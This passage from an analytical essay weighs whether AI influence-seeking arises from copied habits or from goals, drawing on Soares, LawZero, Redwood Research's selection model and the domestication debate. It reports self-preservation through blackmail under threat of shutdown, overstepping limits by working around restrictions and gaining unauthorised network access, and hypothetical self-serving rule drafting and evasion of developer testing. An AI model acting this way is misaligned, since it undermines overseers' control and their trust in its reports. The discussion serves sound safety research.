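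Soares adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Human wants, such as the taste for sugar, once led to many descendants, but contraception shows that people were never aiming for descendants. An AI system trained to do X might similarly end up pursuing various things that went along with X in training. Influence could be one of them, but this argument gives no particular reason to expect it. Soares has a separate argument for influence, which is that a system very good at removing obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

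Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological. If wanting just means steering reliably, then anything that steers reliably wants something, including a large enough collection of habits. The link therefore doesn't rule out habits unless one also shows that they couldn't be that reliable in practice.

### Spotting an opening and seeing it through

When the purchasing assistant drafted the data committee's rules in its own favour, it both recognised the request as an opening and acted to exploit it. If the manager signs the draft, the assistant needs to do nothing more. But the legal department may object to rules that name a single product, a competitor may offer the committee a free trial, or the new chair may prefer to hear from people. The schema "whoever supplies the information gains a say" can get the assistant to write the clause, but it contains nothing about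 how to handle these obstacles.

Evidence about one of these abilities is of little use in judging the other. Grosse and colleagues found that a larger model drew on texts with a similar theme, which is relevant to recognition but not to whether a model would still be working towards the same result after three setbacks.

Noticing and retrying failed steps can make a long attempt much more likely to succeed. Suppose that exploiting an opening takes 50 steps, that each works with probability 0.95, and that one failure ruins the attempt. The attempt then succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If the system instead notices every failure and retries the step once, with the same chance of success, each step fails with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the attempt succeeds with probability 0.9975⁵⁰, or about 88 per cent.

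More generally, if *p* is the chance that a step works at first, *n* the chance that the system notices a failure, and *r* the chance that the second try works, then

P(success) = (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *n* × *r*)⁵⁰

With *p* at 0.95, the other two numbers make a large difference.

| Failures noticed (*n*) | Second tries that work (*r*) | All 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Half | 95% | 26% |
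| All | 50% | 28% |
| All | 95% | 88% |

A system that never retried could also reach 88 per cent, but it would have to fail at one step in 400 instead of one in 20. To explain this by habit, one would have to suppose that the system's schemas fit new details twenty times more reliably, when a little ability to recover would achieve the same result.

The argument is much weaker for short openings. Five steps that each have a 0.95 chance of success will all succeed about 77 per cent of the time without retries, and the committee's rules might take only two or three. Even an 8 per cent success rate could be enough where thousands of copies of one assistant keep meeting the same kind of opening. The argument counts against the habit explanation when openings are both long and rare. If governments negotiate a treaty on access to computing power once in a generation, a system can't make up for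 a low success rate with many attempts.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. If the legal department has a rule against naming products, the same clause will fail every time the assistant submits it. The assistant needs a different clause or a different way to reach the committee.

### Why training might favour planning

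In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Part of their case is that training an AI to succeed tends to produce wanting. Their online supplement *Learning to Want* defines wanting by behaviour, as Soares had, but its definition covers anticipating obstacles as well as recovering from them.

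Another part of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, explains why selection would favour such behaviour, starting with a thermostat. The simplest kind keeps a house within a narrow range of temperatures in most weather, using a strip of metal that bends as it warms. It doesn't predict or learn, and if its thermometer sticks at a low reading, it runs the heater indefinitely.

A digger wasp sometimes does somewhat better. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched wasps drag a cricket to the burrow, go in to inspect the burrow, and come out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that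 a beaver goes further. It may see a leak as something to stop by whatever means work, and look for different twigs when the first ones are rotten.

Along the way, the animal comes to rely less on a fixed recipe and more on a model of the world that it can use to compare plans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to driving. One driver memorises turns, such as a sharp left at the gas station, while another learns the street map and can work out a route between places never visited before. In a town with 100 destinations, the first driver needs a memorised route for each of the 4,950 pairs of destinations, while the second needs only the streets, perhaps a few hundred of them. When a new shop opens, the first driver needs 100 new routes and the second needs one new address. Even a little planning helps, so selection can build it up gradually.

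The example is good evidence that planning pays off when destinations keep changing, but it doesn't show that training will find planning. Yudkowsky and Soares's own *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the supplement, gives the other side some support. It grants that evolution stumbled on instincts far more easily than on a squirrel that plots to pass on its genes, and adds that gradient descent tends to take whatever mechanism most easily makes behaviour more useful straight away. A large language model has room for many memorised routes, so it may use them for a long time before a map becomes the easier option. Training on tasks that change often and go wrong in different ways should hasten the switch. But the defender of habits relies on these same conditions for broad coverage, so such training could strengthen either mechanism.

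### "When blocked, try another way"

Defenders of habits can answer the arithmetic by saying that noticing a failure and trying again may also be a habit, and an exceptionally well-trained one. Repair manuals, support forums and recipes are full of advice on what to do when something doesn't work. A model that learns programming by reinforcement runs its code, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the code again, and training strengthens whatever eventually passes the test. This schema, "when blocked, try another way", applies to almost any kind of task.

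Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the wasp that skipped the inspection may have been following "higher-level if-then rules" about dropping a step when a script goes wrong. In that case, slightly less rigid reflexes would have looked like insight.

Such a rule can often succeed without any foresight. If a system has five different ways around an obstacle and each works 30 per cent of the time, at least one will work about 83 per cent of the time. None has to be designed for this obstacle, as long as they differ enough that they don't all fail for the same reason.

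But a habit of retrying can't help when a failure allows no second try, as when the manager reads the first draft, loses trust in the assistant and removes it from the project. If one failure in five is final in this way, the chance of success in the 50-step example falls from 88 to about 55 per cent. A planner that foresees the manager's reaction can avoid writing that draft. This is why it matters that *Learning to Want* includes anticipation. The need to foresee final failures is a better argument against habits than the fact that obstacles exist.

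Another problem is that a habit of retrying needs a standard for what counts as being blocked. In programming, a failed test provides one. Suppose the manager crosses out the clause that favours the assistant's reports and asks for a neutral version. If the assistant's standard of success is a draft that the manager accepts, the retry habit will lead it to write neutral rules and give up the influence. If its standard is that the committee should depend on its reports, the same habit will lead it to look for another way to create that dependence, such as a report template that suits its own format. The outcome depends on the target, and most training tasks set a target such as a working program or a satisfied user.

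So a habit of persistence needs a standard that stays fixed while the methods change. The rat's stored strength h(*s*, *a*) depended only on the situation and the action. A persistent habit needs something more like h(*s*, *g*, *a*), where *g* is the current target. For a language model, *g* may be the user's instruction, which stays in the model's context while it works. Such a system changes what it does when the instruction changes, and it switches methods when one fails. It doesn't have to calculate what its actions will lead to, or whether the outcome is still worth having.

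Enough habits of this kind come close to a goal, at least for the task in the instruction. They don't amount to a goal of gaining influence unless influence is part of the target or gaining it is a way to finish the task. An assistant asked to cut purchasing costs might press for access to more of the company's data because each new source helps it find savings, and it would keep asking for as long as access served the task.

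### What depends on the word "goal"

If having a goal means only wanting in the behaviourist sense, which is reliably steering towards a target, Soares and the defender of habits may no longer disagree. Broad training would supply schemas for spotting openings and habits of checking and retrying, and a system that combined these with a steady target would have a goal in this sense. Defenders of the reply from familiarity offered it as an alternative to a goal, but it would then be an account of how training builds one.

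A deflationist, who treats talk about an AI system's goals as convenient shorthand for what it does, can accept this because it makes no claim about inner states. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that a crafty sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences at all. By the behaviourist standard, we should, to the extent that this reasoning helps us predict what the system will do.

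This agreement limits the claim that AI systems could seek influence without goals, because the claim could then hold only for patterns too weak to gain influence reliably. Such patterns might still matter if there were many short openings, but they couldn't explain how a system pursues a long and difficult one to the end.

If a goal must be a represented outcome, the two views make different predictions, so the distinction is more than a choice of words. A system with only habits should do well against familiar kinds of obstacle and badly against others, even when the unfamiliar ones are objectively easier. It should also stick with a method that works when a much better one becomes available, because it looks for another method only when the current one fails, whereas a planner should switch. Outcome devaluation should also separate them. If the company decided to ignore the committee's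 advice, a planner that sought influence in order to use it should lose interest, while a system with only habits should carry on.

### Agency that nobody designed

*Goals Without Authors* takes a position between these two. The essay, from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero, distinguishes explicit from implicit agency. Agency is explicit when developers put a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until the task is done, so anyone who inspects the system can see why it persists. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and that comes from something training did to the model.

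LawZero traces implicit agency to both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A model picks up goal-directedness in pretraining because human text is full of people who express goals and act on them. For example, people generally don't want to die, and researchers have seen models resist being shut down. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this tendency by rewarding the model for getting results, which pushes it towards acting as a coherent agent.

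The defender of habits could agree with the part about pretraining. The part about reinforcement learning, in which training for results turns imitation into pursuit, is closer to Soares. On this account, a pattern could start as a habit and become more like a goal as training continues. In *The Scientist AI*, also from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) likewise treat agency as a matter of degree, which they say depends on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want to build a highly intelligent system with few affordances and little goal-directedness. If that is possible, a system could understand openings without being disposed to take them. This doesn't contradict Soares, whose claim is about completing long tasks, not understanding them.

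The evidence for implicit agency is suggestive but hard to interpret. In LawZero's most striking case, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside address and used company hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked for this, and computing capacity would help with many goals. But the web also has plenty of text about people mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, so habit could also explain the case. According to the essay, such studies tend to find signs of implicit agency without showing where it comes from.

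The essay also cites an experiment in which models with access to a fictional company's email resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown. A Claude model stopped doing so once it was instructed to put ethical principles first. LawZero concludes from the evidence as a whole that training hardwires such drives too deeply for patches to suppress them reliably. But one instruction stopped the blackmail, at least in that setting, which makes it look less like a deep drive and more like a response that only some contexts trigger.

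### How persistent agents have become

Soares was writing about models that soon lost their way in long tasks. By 2026 that was no longer true. In seven test runs that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, analysed in September 2026, the model worked on a single security exercise for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Soares's view implies that behaviour resembling wanting should have increased along with this ability. In one sense it must have, since working on a hard exercise for 34 hours requires getting past obstacles. A more informative question is whether agents have also become more likely to push past obstacles that people put there on purpose.

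Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and systems. In several of them, a model worked around a restriction it met. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The report can't show a trend, however. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that it doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. A company that searches harder will also find more cases, even if its models haven't changed.

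The September analysis covers four more serious incidents, in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic attributes them partly to recklessness, which it defines as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and in some cases the models tried to stop. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, though only 9.2 million of them showed enough signs of internet access to warrant a closer look.

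This fits the idea that the target comes from the task and that a model gains access on the way. Carlsmith reads the wider record similarly in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do it to complete the task or to serve some easily recognised aim, such as being helpful. He allows that some may have come to value survival or power for its own sake, which would be the kind of goal that the goal-free view does not assume.

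More capable models have not always been more persistent in getting past restrictions. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

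If the drop is real, models can learn to keep going past some kinds of obstacle and stop at others. A habit could be selective in this way, since rats can learn which lever goes with which signal. A goal could be too, if it were to solve the exercise within the rules. Carlsmith hopes to make AI systems safe largely through motivations of this sort, which lead a system to refuse certain kinds of action whatever they would achieve. He also warns that a system with long-term aims may look for the nearest strategy that its scruples don't rule out. Stopping at a restriction, like exploiting an opening, has to carry over to cases that weren't in training.

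## The case that copied patterns do not add up to influence-seeking

If a habit of exploiting openings can carry over to situations that weren't in training, so can a habit of leaving them alone. Books and websites describe civil servants who choose which papers reach the minister, but they also describe civil servants who hand over everything, secretaries who take accurate minutes, officials who leave the room when they have a stake in the outcome, and presidents who step down when their terms end. A model that learned the general forms of influence-seeking from this text will also have learned those of deference, honesty and giving up power. Broad training makes it likely that a new opening will resemble something the model has seen, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect the model to seek influence.

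Supporters of the other main rival to the reply from familiarity accept that language models copy patterns of behaviour from people, including bad ones, but doubt that the copies add up to influence-seeking. Text supplies patterns that favour many different kinds of behaviour, and they think the people who then select among AI systems mostly select for obedience.

### When schemas compete

In the worked example of the purchasing assistant, three stored cases of people gaining influence by supplying information gave the influence-seeking response a strength of 1.47, above the threshold of 1. The example left out cases that favour other responses. Suppose the model has also stored two cases of someone deferring to the person in charge: a clerk who asked the council how it wanted its minutes kept, and an adviser who let the client choose whose figures to use. These are closer to the committee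 case, at distances of 0.2 and 0.3, because in both someone in authority asked for help, as the manager did. With weights of 1, they give deference a strength of 0.819 + 0.741, or about 1.56. This is more than 1.47, so if the stronger response wins, the assistant writes neutral rules.

| | Defer | Seek influence | Stronger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cases | 1.56 | 1.47 | Defer |
| Twice as much text, same mixture | 3.12 | 2.94 | Defer |
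| Influence-seeking weights up 10% | 1.56 | 1.62 | Seek influence |
| Both sets of weights up 10% | 1.72 | 1.62 | Defer |

Doubling the text doubles both totals, so deference stays ahead. For influence-seeking to come out ahead instead, the defender of habits needs a reason why training would favour the influence-seeking cases over the others. In this example, raising their weights by just over 6 per cent would be enough. But I chose distances that put the two responses almost level, and in a real model either could be far ahead.

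The result also depends on how a model turns strengths into choices. Language models usually pick each piece of text at random, with better odds for likelier pieces. If the assistant chose between the two responses in proportion to their strengths, it would seek influence about 49 per cent of the time before the weights rose by 10 per cent and about 51 per cent afterwards. So the objection shows that we can't use breadth to predict how common influence-seeking would be, not that it would be rare.

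The patterns a model copies can depend on the context of the request. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that language models appear to deceive and blackmail largely because they are good at continuing stories. A model will write like a rogue AI when the scenario suggests one, just as it will declare love in a romance. If he is right, the most dramatic incidents are weak evidence of how a purchasing assistant would behave in ordinary work. A manager's request for committee rules doesn't suggest a rogue AI, though it might lead the model to copy office politics.

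### Domesticated, not wild

Reinforcement learning and testing change the balance that pretraining leaves, so much depends on the direction of that change. In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich respond to the evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the differences. AI development meets all three, since many systems exist, developers keep some and drop others, and new systems take over features of old ones. Hendrycks infers that selection will make AI systems selfish, as it usually does with animals.

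Boudry and Friederich accept the conditions but reject the inference, because dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by keeping aggressive ones from having puppies. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this criterion current AI systems are domesticated. People decided to build, test and release each model, including GPT-4 and GPT-5, and companies have good reason to discard a system that seems deceitful or power-hungry.

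A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select AI systems for lethality. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI systems could "go feral" if they began to copy themselves without supervision, and might then evolve the selfish traits Hendrycks fears.

A system that understood how its developers select systems might also hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would do so only if it were already selfish, so this explanation of selfishness comes close to assuming it. For the outcome to count as Darwinian, selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good argument against the view that natural selection will produce scheming. It is weaker against the habit view, because a system can seek influence by habit without hiding it.

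In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry bases a different objection on what counts as deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings has no idea what it is doing, but its genes spread if the markings fool predators, which gives biologists a reason to say that the deception serves the genes' interests. Boudry finds no such feedback for a deployed language model, because fooling a user does not affect the model's future propagation. If anything, he argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, deception harms a model's prospects, because AI companies retrain models that they catch deceiving. The same objection applies to influence. If a self-serving draft does nothing to preserve whatever produced it, it only imitates human behaviour, and nothing makes the next such draft more likely.

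Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, reaches similar conclusions in a 2025 essay called *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which he revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* in January 2026. Drexler compares what evolution and machine learning select. Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that dies before it reproduces leaves nothing behind, so survival comes first. Machine learning selects parameters, architectures (the designs of networks), training procedures and data, according to how well the resulting system does its tasks. Even a version that performs badly contributes something, because the algorithm uses its errors to adjust the parameters. Training does not optimise for a system's own persistence. Drexler adds that it is often unclear what would persist, since a single application may call up dozens of models for brief jobs and then drop them.

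This is a strong argument against expecting a built-in survival drive, but a weaker one against influence-seeking habits, because a habit is a feature of the parameters, which training selects. A pattern could grow stronger from one version to the next even though developers shut down every system that had it. Drexler himself describes a "mimicry channel", through which models learn from the writing of people who want to live, gain power and gather resources. A suitable context can then activate what they learned, which is close to what the defender of habits means by activation. Drexler finds a learned, context-dependent pattern less alarming than a drive that organises everything else, because people can modify it more easily. He expects the main harm to come from systems that people have selected for pleasing them, and that erode human judgment and agency in the process.

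### The exchange over evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think domestication is less secure than this. Their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They warn that current research is gradually moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replied in a letter to the journal, and the three answered it in July.

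One of their objections is that domestication seems to require central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public. Developers may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement or for evading filters, and adversaries for offensive capability. Boudry answers that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan, and people have bred dogs in many different directions. If an AI system is addictive because someone selected for that trait, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes.

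That answer rebuts a claim about blind evolution, but influence-seeking habits could arise without blind evolution. If many buyers independently preferred assistants that their colleagues came to rely on, their choices would all favour assistants that gain influence, even though each buyer was choosing deliberately, as a breeder does, and for good reasons.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which hardly affected human control over the animals, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves. A purchasing assistant is useful partly because it can draft rules that people accept, and the same skill can gain it influence.

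Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, stress that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to catch. Suppose one version of the assistant writes itself into the rules once in every 10,000 requests. A test of 1,000 requests would miss the habit about 90 per cent of the time, but a million requests in deployment would produce about 100 cases. Boudry grants that developers may not understand what happens inside their systems, and notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics. However, a self-serving clause that reads like sensible administration is harder to recognise than a dog bite.

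Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. Boudry insists that training produces only the appearance of deception, though he allows that the appearance can be worrying enough. Müller and colleagues have the better argument about influence, because a committee can depend on the assistant's reports even if nothing in the assistant had an interest in the outcome. But they don't explain why such cases should become more common, and Boudry's point about feedback still counts against them there.

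The two sides also disagree about how close an ecosystem is. Müller and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and another in which they copied themselves without permission by exploiting security flaws. Boudry thinks some systems will probably go feral and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he expects no catastrophe, only a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Rana and Singh (2026), in another letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a measurable way to tell when a deployment is evolvable enough to need controls.

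### How training keeps or drops a pattern

Training can supply feedback even when systems don't reproduce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how this works for cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI system that affect its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot grab any rubbish in front of it. Mallen uses "influence" for the degree to which a pattern is responsible for the system's own actions. This is different from influence over people, so "hold" is a clearer word.

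To predict whether a pattern will keep its hold, one works through these steps:

1. Find out what the pattern makes the system do in each training situation.
2. Trace how those actions affect the reward. For a coding agent, the reward might be the number of tests that its program passes plus a score from another model that judges the work.
3. Work out the change in hold. The algorithm strengthens computations that led to high reward and weakens those that led to low reward.
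4. Add the developers' decisions. They test the trained system, and may retrain it or refuse to deploy it.
5. Allow for the starting point. Pretraining makes some patterns common from the outset, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a pattern that never occurs in training.

A simplified formula for the effect of reward is

change in hold ∝ (average reward when the pattern acts) − (average reward in the same situations when it doesn't)

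Suppose an AI assistant shares long tasks with other programs. The group finishes 75 per cent of its tasks when the assistant gets the others to rely on its notes, and 70 per cent when it doesn't. If each finished task earns a reward of 1, this pattern raises the average reward by 0.05, so training strengthens it. This can happen without the developers meaning to encourage influence or the assistant wanting it. If a grader deducted 0.1 each time the assistant got the others to rely on its notes, the pattern would lower the average reward by 0.05, and training would weaken it.

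Accidental rewards of this kind could give the influence-seeking cases the extra 10 per cent of weight that tips the committee example. They also meet part of Boudry's demand for feedback, because the pattern persists in the parameters as a result of what the behaviour achieves, without any system having to survive or reproduce. But this feedback stops when training stops. If the assistant's parameters are fixed by the time it drafts the committee's rules, the draft can't strengthen the pattern behind it unless developers later train on the conversation or keep that version because customers depend on it. Both are possible, but the second would provide very weak feedback, since a customer's decision to renew a contract reflects thousands of pieces of work and one clause would hardly affect it.

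### Influence or only task success?

Reward rose in that example because the group finished more tasks, and the assistant's notes may simply have been good. Good notes help the group succeed and also lead the other programs to rely on them, so success and reliance would go together throughout training even if reliance contributed nothing. At the committee, an assistant with a habit of getting others to rely on it would add a clause favouring its own reports, whereas one with a habit of writing good notes would try to write good rules and would leave the clause out because it doesn't make the rules better.

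Mallen argues that selection favours seeking whatever correlates with selection, provided the correlation holds when the system acts on it. If developers tend to keep systems they praise, they will tend to keep a system that seeks praise. Others' reliance on a system could also correlate with selection, but task success will usually correlate more closely. If some training tasks go badly when the assistant pushes others to rely on it, the habit of writing good notes will earn more reward, and selection will favour it. If encouraging reliance and doing good work always occur together in training, selection won't favour either habit over the other, and the result will depend on which was stronger or simpler to begin with. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen stresses that the same behaviour in training can lead to very different results in deployment, depending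 on what motivated it.

Training therefore selects mainly for task success. It selects for influence-seeking only where gaining influence helps cause that success, as it might when a system has to win a negotiation, direct a team of other agents or persuade a user to accept a plan. The behavioural selection model doesn't establish how much of training consists of such tasks. The sceptic's case is therefore fairly strong for most office work and weaker for agents that developers train to manage others.

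Selection may also favour something more ambitious than either habit. Mallen uses "fitness-seeker" for a system that pursues its own selection, or a close cause of it such as reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several kinds. Some pursue the reward for the current task. Others care only about the rewards that follow their current action, which reinforcement learning combines into a quantity called the return:

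Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Each *r* is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A third kind, the deployment influence-seeker, tries to be the system doing the work after release, even if it must give up reward. Developers could tell it from a reward-seeker by credibly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour. The reward-seeker would accept, even though developers would then try to remove the tendency. The influence-seeker would turn the offer down so that it could stay in place.

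Fitness-seekers have goals, so they fit Soares's view better than the habit view. Mallen expects them for a reason similar to the objection from novelty. A collection of narrow habits does badly on a new kind of training task. If the system already knows what would earn reward there, training strengthens the more general pattern of acting on that knowledge. Mallen allows that developers may use so few kinds of reward that one narrow habit for each would be enough. *Fitness-Seekers* also says rote patterns are probably less dangerous, because they are less ambitious and may behave coherently only in the usual circumstances.

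Someone who defends the habit explanation can still use part of this argument. Mallen compares it to how language models learn general rules of thumb as well as particular texts, because training reinforces a general rule more often. That frequent reinforcement would favor a general habit, such as making oneself the source of information, as much as a general goal.

Testing is supposed to correct what reward gets wrong, which is domestication as Boudry describes it. But Mallen warns that if developers keep removing the fitness-seekers they notice, they may end up with ones they don't notice. The same could happen with habits, since testing will catch a clumsy bid for influence but may miss one that looks like good service and even pleases the tester.

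### Many small episodes

Suppose training leaves the assistant with a weak and inconsistent tendency, so that it sometimes writes itself into the rules but usually defers. Even if no plan connects these episodes, every clause that names the assistant's reports adds to the influence of the same product. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) gives a related reason for some reassurance about fitness-seekers, which is that copies of a reward-seeking model don't share a goal. Each copy cares only about its own reward and would report another to earn more. That reassurance doesn't extend to copies with the same habit, because their effects add up without a shared goal.

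Whether the episodes accumulate depends on how long their effects last. Suppose that every year a fraction *g* of the companies without such a clause adopt one, and a fraction *r* of the companies with one remove it. The share of companies with the clause then settles at

share = *g* / (*g* + *r*)

If 2 per cent of companies without the rule adopt it each year and 20 per cent of those with it remove it, the share with the rule settles at about 9 per cent. If only 2 per cent remove it, the share climbs towards half. Deference in other companies doesn't cancel these gains, because neutral rules leave the assistant's influence roughly unchanged. Regular reviews would keep the share down, but office rules often stay in place after everyone has forgotten why they exist.

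Copied patterns add up to influence-seeking only if the separate episodes push in the same direction. If the assistant favoured its own reports in one company, the buyers' spreadsheets in the next and a competitor's product in a third, it would affect many decisions without gaining much influence for itself. The sceptic can fairly claim, at most, that because human text is so varied, a model that imitates whichever character the context suggests could behave badly quite often and still show no overall tendency to seek influence.

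Copies can also affect one another. Mallen describes how a rare episode might spread through memory files, shared documents or further training, and cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. Mallen is mainly concerned with ambitious goals, which would give a system a reason to recruit other copies. A habit gives no such reason, but it could spread by accident if one copy's rules became another copy's template. If a document in the model's context counts like a stored case, a self-serving template at a distance of 0.1 would add about 0.90 to the influence-seeking response, raising it from 1.47 to about 2.38, well above deference at 1.56. A neutral template would add the same amount to deference, so the first few sets of rules that companies adopt could matter more than the assistant's original leaning.

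## Does breadth of training extend what a model can handle?

Deference and influence-seeking can compete at the data committee only if the committee is similar enough to earlier cases to trigger them. Defenders of the habit explanation say broad training makes such similarity common. A critic can answer that this claim is too easy to make, because every opening resembles something in human text if described loosely enough.

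### When everything is familiar

Suppose a company runs forty copies of the purchasing assistant, one for each department. Whenever two suppliers are nearly equal, each copy picks the one that lets it read price lists directly. Each choice is defensible on its own, but soon suppliers across the industry are opening their systems to the assistant.

Saying that training covered this opening doesn't explain the copies' choices, because the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. Nobody has ever worked as forty copies of themselves, so one might have guessed beforehand that training didn't cover the case. After seeing the result, it is easy to say that the copies acted like a buyers' cartel or a bloc of voters, which are both common in human text. If the copies had split their choices evenly, it would have been just as easy to say that the case was too strange to trigger anything.

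The claim that a new opening is familiar to a broadly trained model can be trivial if the opening is described too abstractly. Every opening fits "someone acts and ends up better off", but so does almost everything else, so we can't predict from that what a system will do. Familiarity would be informative for a more specific relation, such as "whoever supplies the information gains a say", but someone would still have to show that models recognize this relation and respond to it in new cases.

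The simplest way to make the claim testable is to fix a measure of similarity before looking at what the system does. People could rate how alike two situations are, or the distances could come from a different model's representations. The defender then has to say how close an opening must be to situations in training for the pattern to appear, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. The defender can also use the measure to predict openings that the system will miss. A good candidate is the advantage open to the forty copies. A planner could find it by working out what forty identical choices add up to, but a system relying on a habit learned from stories about individuals would probably miss it.

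Researchers can also look for the source of a behaviour by estimating which training documents contributed most to an answer, then retraining the model without them. If the committee draft came from stories about secretaries and civil servants, a model trained without such stories should write it less often. Versions of all these tests exist for arithmetic, grammar and images.

### Tasks on a sphere

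Similarity is easiest to fix in advance when the tasks are mathematical. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tasks of one simple form. Each task is a hidden list of ten weights, *w*. The model sees up to 50 examples, each with ten random numbers *x* and an answer

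*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀

and has to predict the answer that goes with the last *x*. Its own parameters don't change while it does this. It has to use the examples in front of it, which is called in-context learning.

Goddard and colleagues gave every list of weights the same length, so each task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The angle between two points measures how different the tasks are. At 0 degrees they are the same task. At 90 degrees, the answers to one don't help you predict the answers to the other, and at 180 degrees every answer has the opposite sign. The training tasks all came from a cap around one point, the pole. A cap's size is the angle from the pole to its edge, so a 90-degree cap is a hemisphere and a 180-degree cap is the whole sphere. Goddard and colleagues trained twelve models on caps from 15 to 180 degrees and tested each on tasks from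 all over the sphere.

Models trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. With larger caps, the models did about equally well everywhere, even near the south pole. A task at the south pole is 60 degrees from the edge of a 120-degree cap, so these models handled tasks quite unlike any they had trained on.

The change came at about the same angle in models with two, three or ten layers, and with tasks of three dimensions as well as ten. A 120-degree cap covers 75 per cent of an ordinary sphere but about 94 per cent of a ten-dimensional one, so the threshold doesn't seem to depend on the share of possible tasks that training covered. But it moved to about 135 degrees when the experimenters added noise to the answers or asked for one of two labels instead of a number. The number of training tasks also mattered. In a further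 480 models, trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, those trained on a few widely scattered tasks did badly even on new tasks inside the cap.

This result gives the defender of habits a better answer to the triviality charge than "everything resembles something". The experimenters fixed the distances beforehand and trained models on part of a space, and past a measurable degree of breadth the models handled the rest. But the required breadth was large. To apply the result to influence-seeking, one would have to say how wide a cap human text covers, and nobody knows how to measure the angle between situations such as office politics and treaty negotiations.

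Narrow training also had an advantage when examples were few. Models with small caps then beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method, on tasks within the cap because they had learned which weights to expect. A learner that made ideal use of its training would never guess weights outside the cap, since it had never seen any there. The models that succeeded outside the cap did so because they had not fit their training perfectly. Selection may therefore keep a narrow habit as long as the training openings are alike, since that habit works better on them than a general one.

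All of these tasks were weighted sums, and only the weights were new, so the novelty was closer to surface than to structural. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the form as well. They trained separate models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks. When given examples of a kind of function it had not trained on, each model behaved much like the best-fitting function of the kind it had trained on, so the model trained on linear functions in effect fitted a straight line to a curve.

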